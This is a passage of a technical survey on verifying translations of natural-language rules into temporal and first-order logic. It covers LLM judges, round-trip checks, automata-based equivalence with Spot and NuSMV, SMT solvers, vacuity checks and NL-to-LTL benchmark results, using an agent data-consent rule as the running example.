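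The round trip was much stricter, and whether that made it worse depends on the measure. F1 does not count wrong statements that are correctly rejected, while the share of wrong statements rejected makes up half of balanced accuracy. Yu and colleagues do not state how many wrong statements the test contained, but the round trip would have had the higher balanced accuracy if there were fewer than about 66 for every 100 correct ones.

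Even so, a check that rejects half of all correct translations is inconvenient, and the blind round trip in *claimcheck* did not reject them at that rate. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The table includes two other studies for comparison.

| Study | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Source of the labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amster and colleagues | Taken from benchmarks, over half with harmless edits | Deliberate edits | Proof, or the rule behind the edit | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
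| Yu and colleagues | Written by models | Models' own mistakes | People | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Written by hand, unedited | Deliberate edits | The way each item was made | GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Written by models | Models' own mistakes | Randomized tests against a reference | GPT-oss-120B |

The problems in *Mathesis* come from China's college entrance examination, and models' mistakes on them can be subtler than negating a theorem. One problem asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it changes by a constant amount from term to term. A model's formalization included this as an assumption, which makes the proof circular. Subtle mistakes should mainly cause a judge to accept incorrect statements, so they do not explain why the round trip rejected so many correct ones.

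Prompts and models are more likely causes. In *claimcheck*, the describing model has instructions to leave out structure that carries no meaning, and the judge has a list of acceptable rewrites. In *Mathesis*, only the direct judge had detailed guidance, with four criteria and an instruction to compare the components step by step. *Mathesis* also used DeepSeek-V3 for every role, and a poor description of a correct statement is enough to make a round trip fail. Neither study separates the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

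LeanScorer, the method with the highest F1, applies clause coverage without a back-translation. A model lists the conditions and conclusions of the English problem, then compares each one with the formal statement and rates it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. Any major inconsistency reduces the overall score to zero. *FormalRx* (2026) reimplemented LeanScorer with the same model and cut-off, and reports comparable performance.

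### Clause coverage in both directions

The judges that Liu and colleagues compared in their work on conditions for Java programs also had difficulty with models' own mistakes. Their preferred judge, the one from the list-insertion example, also receives the Java method's documentation. It returns a score from −1 (complete contradiction) to 1 (full agreement), and the system averages eight such scores.

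They compared the methods by AUROC, the measure from Frias's audit, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Back-translation | Documentation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | No | Yes | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip | Yes | No | 0.610 |
| Entailment in both directions | Yes | No | 0.608 |
| Clause coverage | Yes | No | 0.618 |
| Clause coverage | Yes | Yes | 0.659 |

All five scores are low. Clause coverage with documentation did best overall, but its lead over the direct judge is small and could come from the round trip, the division into clauses or both. Without documentation, neither the simple round trip nor clause coverage beat the direct judge. The ranking also varied between datasets. On 39 human-written statements, entailment in both directions scored 0.737 and clause coverage with documentation scored 0.664. On a small set where the Java code contained bugs, clause coverage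 with documentation scored 0.510, hardly better than guessing.

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. On the largest dataset, with GPT-oss-120B, it kept 99.2% of the correct candidates. Of the candidates it kept, 88.1% were correct, compared with 85.3% of the model's first attempts without any filter, so the judge removed few of the wrong ones. The complete system was more precise, at 92.8%, partly because it also runs the candidate conditions on test inputs.

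Liu and colleagues label two conditions equivalent if a randomized search finds no input on which they differ. The search could miss a rare difference, and a judge that noticed it would then be marked wrong.

### Errors that judges miss

#### Missing and added conditions

*Clover* has the clearest evidence on omissions. In its docstring check, GPT-4 writes three descriptions of a program from its contract alone. A separate call then decides whether each description matches the original docstring, which says in English what the program does, and the check passes if at least one matches.

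The check accepted all 60 correct items. It rejected 70% of the items with an altered docstring and 70% of those with changes to both the contract and the code. For items with a weakened contract, Sun and colleagues print "24/60 (60%)", although 24 out of 60 is 40%. Another of their tables gives an acceptance rate of 0.4, which supports a 60% rejection rate. The same inconsistent entry appears for items where they weakened both the contract and the docstring. Those two texts may still agree, so accepting them is not necessarily a mistake.

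According to Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 was good at finding contradictions but often overlooked information that one docstring had and the other lacked, even though it was prompted to make sure all details were the same. Repeating the check lowered the rejection rates for faulty items, because an item passed if any attempt succeeded. With ten attempts, the rates fell to 57% for altered docstrings, 45% for altered contracts and code, and 22% for weakened contracts.

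In a formal check on the same items, GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the existing one. With one attempt, the check rejected 95% of the items with an altered docstring and all items in the other two classes. It also rejected 15% of the correct items, mainly because GPT-4 made syntax errors in Dafny.

Newer judges do better on this material. The Dafny part of *claimcheck* uses the same three classes of wrong item. Its blind round trip rejected 94.5% of them and accepted 91.7% of the correct items. Different prompts may explain some of the improvement. *Clover* has no direct judge for comparison, so its results cannot show whether the back-translation helped GPT-4.

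#### Details that disappear in translation

A judge cannot find an error that x' does not mention. In Liu and colleagues' list-insertion example, one candidate condition fails with an error when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". Its description, x', mentions only that the element at the index "equals the inserted element". This matches the original statement's meaning, so the judge gave a perfect score of 1, although test inputs revealed the error.

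A judge that reads the formal statement directly could detect such a fault, which is one reason not to dismiss direct judges. But the plain direct judge in *claimcheck* missed about a quarter of the Dafny pairs in which the requirement had been altered.

#### Correct clauses in the wrong place

Checking clauses one by one can miss an error in how they fit together. Yu and colleagues found formal statements whose conclusion was "True", which leaves nothing to prove. LeanScorer passed some of them because the conditions and conclusions from the original problem all appeared somewhere in the statement. A translated rule could fail in the same way, for example by treating an obligation as a condition. "If the user asks, the agent deletes the data" could become "If the agent deletes the data, the user has asked for it", which has the same parts but doesn't require the agent to delete anything.

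### Correct statements that judges reject

Judges still reject some statements because of harmless differences in logical structure. With the list of acceptable rewrites, the direct judge in *claimcheck* rejected 18% to 36% of the statements with harmless edits, depending on the language. The blind round trip rejected 10% to 23% of them, and also 5% to 22% of the untouched originals.

Differences in convention can also lead a model to misjudge a statement. In an example that Yu and colleagues give for LeanScorer, the English problem numbers the terms of a sum from 1, while the Lean statement counts from 0 and adds 1 to each index. The model correctly identified the two numberings as equivalent but still rated the difference as a minor inconsistency in two places. It was right to flag a more important error in the same statement, where "s is less than t" had become "s is less than or equal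 to t".

A more tolerant judge, however, may miss errors. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues allow "minor reasonable supplementation", such as explicit limits on an index, and tell the judge to ignore fine detail. This suits Java documentation, which often leaves such limits unstated. In the consent rule, the faulty U adds only that the user must eventually consent again, and a tolerant judge might accept that as a reasonable supplement.

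## How does a machine decide that two formulas mean the same?

An equivalence algorithm detects even small differences that a tolerant judge could overlook, such as the one between W and U. It searches for a trace on which one formula is true and the other false, and either finds one or proves that none exists. It can't check the traces one by one, because there are infinitely many and each is infinitely long. The usual method is to convert each formula into a finite machine that reads traces, and then search the machines.

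Below, f is the correct formula for the consent rule, G(w → (¬s W c)), and g is the formula we compare it with. In a round trip, g would be f'.

### From formula to automaton

The machine is a Büchi automaton, a finite set of states with moves between them. It begins in a start state and reads the trace one step at a time. The propositions true at each step determine which moves are possible. Some states are accepting. Because a trace has no last step, the automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.

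The automaton for f needs two states. "Open" is the start state, and the automaton is in "barred" after a withdrawal without new consent.

| Current state | What is true at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| open | w is false, or c is true | open |
| open | w is true, c and s are false | barred |
| open | w and s are true, c is false | none |
| barred | c is true | open |
| barred | c and s are false | barred |
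| barred | s is true, c is false | none |

Both states are accepting, so the automaton accepts every trace on which it never gets stuck. In the earlier trace D, the user withdraws, consents, withdraws again, and the agent then sends data. The automaton moves to barred, back to open, to barred again, and then has no move.

Replacing W with U leaves the automaton's states and moves unchanged but makes "open" the only accepting state. When a user withdraws consent and never returns, the U automaton stays in "barred" forever and rejects the trace, while the automaton for f accepts it.

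A program can build such automata without any knowledge of consent or data. It splits each temporal operator into what must hold now and what must hold at the next step. For example, a U b is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and a U b is true at the next step. Each state of the automaton records which parts of the formula still have to come true. The split alone would let b be postponed forever, so every U adds an acceptance condition: infinitely often, either b is true or the current state does not require a U b. W splits the same way but adds no such condition.

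This construction works for every LTL formula. Rozier and Vardi (2011), in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, restate the underlying theorem that every formula of length n has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula and has at most 2^O(n) states. The bound is exponential because a state can record any combination of the formula's parts. Their automata are "generalized", meaning they can have several acceptance conditions, such as one for each U.

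### Searching for a trace that separates two formulas

Two formulas, f and g, are equivalent if no trace satisfies f and ¬g, and no trace satisfies g and ¬f. Spot, an open-source library for research and teaching (Duret-Lutz, 2026, *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot*), tests for this. According to Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, the program builds automata for f, ¬f, g and ¬g, then combines f's automaton with ¬g's, and g's with ¬f's. The formulas are equivalent if both combinations are empty, meaning that they accept no trace. Building an automaton from ¬g saves a lot of work because negating a formula is trivial, while changing a finished Büchi automaton to accept exactly the traces it used to reject can take a lot of computation.

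The combination is a product automaton, which runs two automata on the same trace. Each of its states pairs a state from one automaton with a state from the other. It can move only when both automata can, and it accepts a trace if both do. An endless run through finitely many states has to revisit some state, so a program can test for emptiness by looking for a reachable loop that meets both acceptance conditions. If one exists, it gives a counterexample with a finite beginning followed by a repeating part.

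#### The U version also demands that consent return

Let g be G(w → (¬s U c)). A trace violates g if, after some withdrawal, the agent sends data before the user consents again or the user never consents again. The automaton for ¬g has three states.

- "Waiting" is the start state. The automaton can stay there whatever happens. At a step with w and without c, it can also leave for "pending" if the agent sends nothing, or for "broken" if the agent sends data.
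- In "pending", the automaton stays put as long as c and s are false. It moves to "broken" if the agent sends data without consent, and it has no move if the user consents.
- In "broken", it stays for ever.

"Pending" and "broken" are accepting states. The automaton can read one trace in several ways, depending on the withdrawal at which it leaves "waiting", and it accepts the trace if at least one reading succeeds.

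The product of f and ¬g starts in the pair (open, waiting). A step where only w is true leads to (barred, pending), and from there a step where nothing is true leads back to the same pair. Both states in that pair are accepting, so the search has found a suitable loop. The counterexample is "w, then nothing forever", which satisfies f and violates g.

For the opposite test, the automaton for ¬f is the same three-state machine with only "broken" accepting, because silence alone doesn't violate f. It reaches "broken" only if the agent sends data without consent at or after a withdrawal, and the automaton for g has no move at such a step. The product of the two automata is therefore empty, so every trace that satisfies g also satisfies f.

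#### The R version forbids sending when consent returns

The formula G(w → (c R ¬s)), which uses the operator R ("release"), is another near miss. The part c R ¬s requires the agent to stay silent up to and including the step at which the user consents, or forever if the user never does, whereas W requires silence only before that step.

The two formulas differ on the trace "w, then c and s together", where the agent sends data in the same step in which the user renews consent. Formula f allows this, but the R version forbids it. If a step lasts a day, the R version makes the agent wait until the next day. The English rule doesn't specify whether the agent can send data in the same step, so the counterexample doesn't necessarily reveal an error.

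#### A different-looking formula that is equivalent

The formula ¬F(w ∧ (¬c U (s ∧ ¬c))), where ∧ means "and", is equivalent to f even though it has no G, W or arrow. The equivalence follows from two rules.

1. "Always" is the same as "never not": G a is equivalent to ¬F ¬a. So f is equivalent to ¬F(w ∧ ¬(¬s W c)).
2. A weak until fails exactly when its first part stops being true before its second part has become true: ¬(a W b) is equivalent to ¬b U (¬a ∧ ¬b). With ¬s for a and c for b, this gives ¬c U (s ∧ ¬c).

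In English, this is the "It never happens that ..." sentence, which had a word-count cosine of only 0.22 with the original rule. The change of form does not affect the formal comparison, and both products are empty.

Spot can run this comparison from the command line:

`ltlfilt -f 'G(w -> (!s W c))' --equivalent-to '!F(w & (!c U (s & !c)))'`

The command filters a list of formulas and prints those that are equivalent to the one at the end. Here it prints the formula it started with, but it would print nothing for the U or R version. Spot's own example is that (a U b) U a is equivalent to b U a, which few people would recognize at sight. When two automata differ, Spot's `exclusive_word` function returns a trace that only one of them accepts.

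### Using a model checker

A model checker normally compares a formula with a system. *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) describes this task as containment, meaning that every trace the system can produce must be among those that satisfy the formula. The checker combines the system with an automaton for the negated formula and tests whether the result is empty.

To compare two formulas, one can give the checker a system that does anything at all. Rozier and Vardi call this a universal model, since it generates every trace over the chosen propositions. In NuSMV, three variables without any constraints are enough:

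```
MODULE main
VAR
  w : boolean;
  s : boolean;
  c : boolean;
LTLSPEC (G (w -> ((!s U c) | G !s))) -> (G (w -> (!s U c)))
LTLSPEC (G (w -> (!s U c))) -> (G (w -> ((!s U c) | G !s)))
```

The code expresses ¬s W c as "¬s U c, or always ¬s". The first specification is that f implies the U version, and the second is the converse. The model can produce every trace, so a specification is true of it only if it is true of all traces. The second specification is true, but the first is false, and NuSMV returns a counterexample, such as the trace where the user never consents again.

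This test is equivalent to Spot's, because a trace that violates "f implies g" is a trace that satisfies f and ¬g. Spot builds the states of its automata one by one. *LTL Specifications*, a page of an early NuSMV manual, describes a construction, hidden from the user, that is based on a tableau, a systematic breakdown of the formula into parts. NuSMV is a symbolic checker, so it describes the automaton through yes-or-no variables and constraints between them instead of listing its states.

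### Stronger, weaker or incomparable

An equivalence check tests whether each formula implies the other, and the two results are more informative than the combined one. If g implies f but f does not imply g, then g is stronger, meaning it rules out everything f rules out and more. The table compares f with the three variants and with the formula that lost its G in the first example.

| g | Does f imply g? | Does g imply f? | Result |
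|---|---|---|---|
| G(w → (¬s U c)) | No: w, then nothing | Yes | g is stronger |
| G(w → (c R ¬s)) | No: w, then c and s together | Yes | g is stronger |
| ¬F(w ∧ (¬c U (s ∧ ¬c))) | Yes | Yes | equivalent |
| w → (¬s W c) | Yes | No: nothing, then w, then s | g is weaker |

The U and R versions are both stronger than f, but neither implies the other. "w, then nothing" satisfies the R version and violates the U version, while "w, then c and s together", with nothing afterwards, does the reverse.

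A monitor that enforces a formula stronger than the rule raises false alarms, and one that enforces a weaker formula misses violations. An incomparable formula can cause both errors. Spot has separate options for the two directions of implication, `--imply` and `--implied-by`.

Danso and colleagues ran both tests in NuSMV on translations by seven models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, the reference formula implied the model's formula in 34.45% of cases, the model's formula implied the reference in 31.51%, and both implications held in 24.37%. By subtraction, about 10% of the translations followed from the reference without implying it, so they demanded too little, and about 7% were strictly stronger than the reference. These figures are slightly more consistent with under-specification, although Danso and colleagues interpret the difference as a tendency to over-specify.

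### Rules about every user, and about numbers

LTL formulas combine a fixed list of true-or-false statements. But many rules apply to every user or vehicle, or set a limit on something such as age or speed. First-order logic can express these rules with variables, "for all", "there exists" and arithmetic. A first-order formula is true or false in a given situation, which specifies who and what exists, which statements are true of them, and what the numbers are.

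An SMT solver can compare two such formulas by looking for a situation in which their truth values differ. Amrollahi and colleagues use a solver called Z3 to do this for their Texas statutes. If Z3 shows that no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. If it finds one, that situation is the counterexample.

A faulty translation of the rule "The agent sends a user's data only if that user has consented" might read "If the agent sends anybody's data, somebody has consented." If Ana has consented, Ben hasn't, and the agent sends Ben's data, the rule is broken, but the faulty translation is true because Ana has consented. The difference lies only in where "for all" and "there exists" stand, and the two sentences share most of their words.

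The solver also has built-in theories of numbers. It can distinguish "18 or over" from "over 18" by returning an age of exactly 18 as a counterexample. The result depends on how the vocabulary declares the number. "At least 18" and "more than 17" are equivalent if ages must be whole numbers, but an age of 17.5 separates them if fractions are allowed.

Amrollahi and colleagues check both directions of implication in one query. This decides whether two formulas are equivalent, but when they are not, one counterexample is not enough to tell whether one formula is stronger than the other or the two are incomparable. Separate queries for "f and not g" and "g and not f" would settle this, as they do in LTL.

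### How much computation does this take?

For LTL, the procedure always ends with an answer, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Two formulas f and g are equivalent if neither "f and ¬g" nor "g and ¬f" is satisfiable, meaning true on at least one trace, so checking equivalence takes two satisfiability tests. Testing satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a memory limit.

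Checking time depends mainly on the length of the formula. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites a model-checking algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the formula but only linear in the size of the system. A single rule usually gives a short formula, and the consent rule's automaton has two states. In *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking*, Rozier and Vardi complain that the formulas people typically use to evaluate LTL translation tools are too small to challenge them, so they had to generate large ones.

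A short sentence can still translate into a large formula, and sometimes into a far larger automaton. Suppose each step is a day, and a rule requires the agent to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. An automaton only has to track the age of the oldest open request, which takes about 30 states. If the agent instead has to make a deletion exactly 30 days after every request, the automaton has to track which of the last 30 days had one. There are 2^30 combinations, more than a billion, and every Büchi automaton for this rule needs at least that many states. A symbolic tool can represent them with about 30 yes-or-no variables, but searching them may still take a long time.

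Rozier and Vardi had found in earlier experiments that symbolic tools handled larger formulas much better than tools that list every state. In their 2011 comparison of 30 symbolic encodings, none was best for all the test formulas. They therefore built PANDA, a program that runs several encodings in parallel and stops when the first one finishes.

Formula size becomes a concern when comparing whole rulebooks, because a rulebook's formula joins all its rules with "and". Comparing the rules in pairs takes less computation but is stricter. Two rulebooks can permit the same behaviour but divide it into rules differently, in which case the pairs would not match.

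Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether it is always true. If two formulas are equivalent, a systematic search for a proof will eventually succeed, but if they aren't, the search may never end. In practice, an SMT solver eventually stops searching and returns "unknown". This is most likely for formulas that combine "for all" with an unlimited number of objects, or that multiply unknown numbers together.

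An "unknown" result is evidence neither for nor against a translation, but a system with only two verdicts will misreport it as one of them. The statute experiments grouped together all rules that Z3 did not verify as equivalent, so an "unknown" would have counted as a disagreement. This made no practical difference because all of the queries finished in under a second. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule in isolation, and formulas for clusters of rules that refer to one another might be harder to check.

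### Traces that end

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but an agent's log is finite. Some pairs of formulas are equivalent over one kind of trace but not the other.

Spot's documentation compares GF a, "a is true again and again", with FG a, "from some point on, a is always true". On infinite traces, FG a is stronger, and Spot returns a counterexample that alternates forever between a and ¬a. On finite traces, both formulas mean that a is true at the last step, so they are equivalent.

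Two formulas can also be equivalent on endless traces but not on finite ones. On endless traces, ¬X a and X ¬a are equivalent because there is always a next step, at which a is either true or false. The last step of a finite trace has no next step. Under the usual finite reading, X applied to any formula is false there, so X ¬a is false while ¬X a is true.

Whoever runs the comparison therefore has to choose the kind of trace that the monitor will receive. A common way to use standard tools on finite traces is to add a proposition that is true while the trace lasts and false forever after. TESTAR, a testing tool that calls Spot, inserts such a proposition, named "alive" in its example, into the formula before checking it. Spot's *Code Examples* include a tutorial on formulas with finite semantics.

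### Empty agreement

Any two contradictions count as equivalent, which made the VeriTrans results harder to interpret and can also affect a round trip. If step 1 produces "the agent never sends data, and it eventually sends data" and step 3 produces "the user consents and does not consent", the two formulas pass the formal comparison. So do any two formulas that are true on every trace, such as "the agent sends data or it doesn't" and "if the user withdraws consent, the user withdraws consent".

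#### Checks on a single formula

A rule that nobody could break, or that nobody could keep, is useless, and simple tests can catch both kinds. *LTL satisfiability checking* recommends testing that both a formula and its negation are satisfiable. The first test rules out contradictions, and the second rules out trivial formulas, which are always true. Tools that compare formulas can run both tests. *LTLGuard* (2026) runs the satisfiability test on translated LTL formulas with the BLACK solver. If a formula is satisfiable, the user receives a trace that satisfies it. Otherwise the user receives an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is contradictory on its own, which can help correct the translation.

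The two tests don't catch every empty formula. Rozier and Vardi say that the pattern "always, if b1, then eventually b2" is always true if b2 is always true, and unsatisfiable if b2 is a contradiction. The second claim holds only if b1 is always true. Otherwise, the formula just requires that b1 never happen. Suppose a translator turns the consent rule into G(w → (s ∧ ¬s)). This formula passes both tests, because a trace without a withdrawal satisfies it and a trace with one violates it, but it only requires that users never withdraw consent.

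A further test can catch this case by checking whether the formula can be true on a trace where the condition occurs. For the consent rule, the solver would search for a trace that satisfies both f and F w. Tests like this, which look for formulas that are true for the wrong reasons, are called vacuity checks.

Rozier and Vardi also mention a stronger test, realizability, which takes into account that a system controls only some of the propositions. Here the agent controls s, and the user controls w and c. The correct formula f is realizable, since the agent can always obey it by staying silent. The U version is not, because the agent cannot make a user consent again. A realizability check would therefore reject the U version without comparing it with a second formula. It would not detect the R version or the version that lost its G, because the agent can also satisfy those by staying silent.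 Rozier and Vardi warn that the test requires a great deal of computation.

#### Why mathematics needs a stricter relation

These tests don't help when comparing mathematical theorems, because a true theorem is supposed to be always true. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the proof language Lean, where "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent because Lean's library proves both. A prover can show that either statement implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. Better provers can do this for more pairs, which makes the problem worse. Given prompts that required only a valid proof, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 pairs that make different claims.

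*SemantEq* replaces equivalence with a narrower relation. Each statement has to turn into the other through a chain of permitted steps, of which there are four kinds:

- rearranging the logic without adding or removing any basic statement;
- replacing an expression with another that the library equates with it;
- adding a variable or filling one in;
- weakening, for example by dropping one part of an "and".

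No step in the chain may prove something new. One program searches for such chains and checks its results in several ways. It rejects a direction of the equivalence if it can prove part of the conclusion without the assumption, unless the assumption already asserts that part. It also rejects proofs that derive a contradiction and then use it to prove the conclusion.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of different statements to test these checks. *SemantEq* accepted none of them, while BEq+, an earlier method, accepted 54. But *SemantEq* also misses many pairs that do match. On the main benchmark, it accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. These percentages use labels that the team revised, and it reviewed most of the changed labels because its own programs had not accepted the pairs in both directions. With the published labels, the figures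 are 51.4% and 48.8%. Because *SemantEq* misses equivalent pairs, a rejection doesn't prove that two statements differ, whereas a counterexample in LTL does.

Most rules don't need this stricter relation, because a rule that is always true is already a mistake. The exception is rules whose vocabulary comes with background facts. Suppose a solver is given the facts that every school bus is a vehicle and that every vehicle has an owner. "Every school bus is a vehicle" and "every school bus has an owner" both follow from these facts, so the solver will report them as equivalent. If the background facts contradict each other, it will report any two formulas as equivalent. The remedy is to test first whether the background facts are satisfiable on their own, and then whether each formula, and separately its negation, is satisfiable together with them.

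## How do natural-language-to-LTL benchmarks apply the formal check, and what do they find?

Benchmarks for translation into LTL use a tool such as Spot or NuSMV to test whether a model's formula is equivalent to a reference formula. Both formulas have to use the same names for the atomic propositions. The formulas G(w → (¬s W c)) and G(withdrawn → (¬sending W consent)) may express the same rule, but Spot would report them as different because it matches propositions by name.

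### Giving both formulas the same propositions

The usual remedy is to put a fixed mapping in the prompt, such as "w: the user withdraws consent". The model then only has to arrange the given propositions, so the score no longer includes mistakes in choosing them. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) found that their system's formulas were equivalent to the reference for 27.8% of sentences when the input defined the propositions and 19.3% when it did not.

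Danso and colleagues found that many models used names other than those in the mapping they were given. They left specialized translation models out of their large automatic tests because those models accept only a sentence as input and so can't be given a mapping.

Constrained decoding can enforce a vocabulary while the model writes. At each step, a program blocks any continuation the grammar doesn't allow. *LTLGuard* enforces LTL syntax this way, and Danso and colleagues suggest doing the same for propositions. Restricting a model to w, s and c stops it from inventing names, but also from indicating that a concept is missing. If a rule covered both sending data and selling it, the model might use s for both, and the formula would look complete.

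First-order rules need a schema that lists the permitted predicates and the kinds of things they apply to, as the statute study's vocabulary does. A schema can rule out a formula in which a document gives consent, but it has the same weakness if its designer left out a concept.

Another option is to let the model choose its own names and rename them afterwards. If a program numbers the propositions in order of appearance, both formulas in the opening example become G(p1 → (¬p2 W p3)). But so does G(c → (¬s W w)), which forbids the agent from sending data once the user has consented and allows it after a withdrawal. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses this renaming to remove duplicates from a list of random formulas, which is safe because their propositions have no meaning. In a check on translations, it would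 hide a reversal of the rule. Matching the names by meaning avoids this problem, and Danso and colleagues did so by hand for two sets of 56 sentences.

Even careful renaming fails if the two formulas divide the sentence into propositions differently. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) includes a sentence saying that a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base, and that a rover can too. The reference formula uses one proposition, at_base, for both machines. A translator that wrote drone_at_base and rover_at_base would be more precise, but no one-for-one renaming would make its formula match the reference.

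### Differences that the domain rules out

Two formulas with the same propositions can also differ only in situations that never occur. Compare the consent formula, f, with

G(w → (¬s ∧ X(¬s W c)))

This version always forbids sending data in the same step as a withdrawal. The original f allows it if the user also gives consent in that step. The formulas therefore differ on a trace that begins with w, c and s all true. If the app never records a withdrawal and a consent in the same step, the two formulas agree on every trace the app can produce.

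To compare formulas f and g under an assumption D, a tool checks that no trace satisfies D, f and ¬g, and that none satisfies D, g and ¬f. Here D is G¬(w ∧ c). In NuSMV, adding `INVAR !(w & c)` to the model has the same effect. Someone who knows the app has to confirm D, because a false assumption would hide a real difference.

Bayat and colleagues test translations for a robot that moves between coloured regions. They discarded the formula F(blue ∧ green) because the blue and green regions don't overlap, so the robot could never satisfy it. But they define success as plain equivalence, which makes "eventually be in blue and not in green" a wrong translation of "eventually be in blue", even though the robot always satisfies both or neither.

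### What NuSMV found in translations by seven models

The 447 sentences in the main test by Danso and colleagues come from textbooks and from Little Tricky Logic, a collection based on research into how people misunderstand LTL. A further 294 sentences require operators that refer to the past, such as S ("since"). With S, the consent rule becomes

G(s → ¬(¬c S (w ∧ ¬c)))

In words, whenever the agent sends data, every earlier or current withdrawal has been accompanied or followed by the user's consent. Past operators don't make LTL more expressive, but they can make formulas shorter. They also suit monitors, which have to evaluate an action from what has happened so far.

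Danso and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt.

- The *minimal* prompt lists the operators and the mapping.
- The *detailed* prompt adds a grammar and defines every operator except U. Its version for the main test forbids past operators but then includes four of them in a list of permitted symbols.
- The *Python* prompt defines a class for each operator, such as `Always` and `Until`, and a function that evaluates formulas on a trace. The model completes one line of code, which a program converts to LTL. The function uses finite traces, while LTL equivalence is normally a matter of infinite ones.

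None of the prompts includes the weak-until operator W, so a model would have to write the "unless" in the consent rule as "¬s U c, or G ¬s".

The next table shows the results without examples in the prompt. Each figure is the percentage of equivalent formulas among those NuSMV could compare, calculated from the counts Danso and colleagues report. A dash means they gave no result.

| Model | Main test: minimal | Detailed | Python | Past operators: minimal | Detailed | Python |
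|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 61 | – | – | 72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 60 | – | – | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet | 45 | 58 | 63 | 49 | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 46 | 47 | 56 | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 53 | – | 64 | 66 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 40 | – | 60 | 66 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 20 | – | 38 | 44 | – |

For Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, these figures are about twice the percentages that Danso and colleagues report. The main test has only 447 sentences, but their counts for these two models include 762 to 875 outputs per setting, more than half of which NuSMV could not compare. In the test of past operators, the reported percentages are exactly half of the calculated ones. The reported figures may be lower because each averages a working run with a run that produced nothing usable.

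The same problem may have lowered the main test's overall equivalence rate, which was 24.37%. The paper's averages for the three prompts are all higher, at 46% for Python and 32% for each of the other two.

Danso and colleagues consider the benefit of the Python prompt their most notable finding, but this finding rests partly on a comparison between different models. The three GPT models have results only for the two text prompts, and the two strongest Gemini models have results only for the Python prompt. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have results for all three prompts. In the main test, the Python prompt beat the detailed prompt by about five points for Claude Sonnet and one point for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With past operators, the Python prompt did worse than the detailed prompt for both models.

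The paper's text also reports slightly lower equivalence for past operators, but its tables show higher scores for every model. The two tests use different sentences, so we can't tell from either the text or the tables which operators are harder.

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025. Some of the versions are uncertain, because the paper's list of models gives GPT-4o the identifier of an older GPT-4 release, and its summary credits Claude 3 Sonnet with results that other passages credit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

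In a separate test with the Python prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly decided whether each trace satisfied a given formula. Yet 39% of its comparable translations in the main test were wrong, so evaluating formulas correctly was not enough to translate well.

#### Too weak or too strong?

For past operators, Danso and colleagues also report by model how often each formula implies the other, averaged over all prompts. The table below shows approximate percentages, calculated by subtracting the equivalence rate from each one-way rate. It omits the two models with the doubled counts.

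| Model | Equivalent | Too weak | Too strong | Neither implies the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 14 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 18 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

Most of the wrong formulas are simply stricter or looser than the reference, and the models don't lean consistently in either direction.

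#### Security requirements

Danso and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, on 56 security requirements about, for example, how long a login stays valid and when a user has to log in again. For comparison, they drew 56 sentences from Little Tricky Logic. The table gives the percentage of equivalent formulas.

| Sentences | Mapping in the prompt | No examples | Three examples | Model revises its answer |
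|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes | 53.1 | 37.5 | 59.4 |
| Security | No | 47.2 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Little Tricky Logic | Yes | 46.3 | 53.9 | 50.9 |
| Little Tricky Logic | No | 48.1 | 48.1 | 49.0 |

They conclude that a mapping matters more for security requirements, because the scores fall without one. But the score with three examples rose without a mapping. All three security scores with a mapping are multiples of 1/32, so NuSMV probably compared only 32 of the 56 formulas, of which 17, 12 and 19 were equivalent. With a sample this small, different results for a few formulas would change the ranking.

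Danso and colleagues report that the main source of error in both sets was misplaced temporal operators, which apply to too much or too little of the sentence. The formula that lost its G in the consent example has this kind of error.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Quansah and Bonnah's system translates English into a restricted form of English, with phrases such as "always" and "weakly until", which a program then converts to LTL. They tested it on a tenth of VERIFY, a collection of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields. Although 93.7% of the outputs were well-formed, only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, which shows how little a syntax check can establish.

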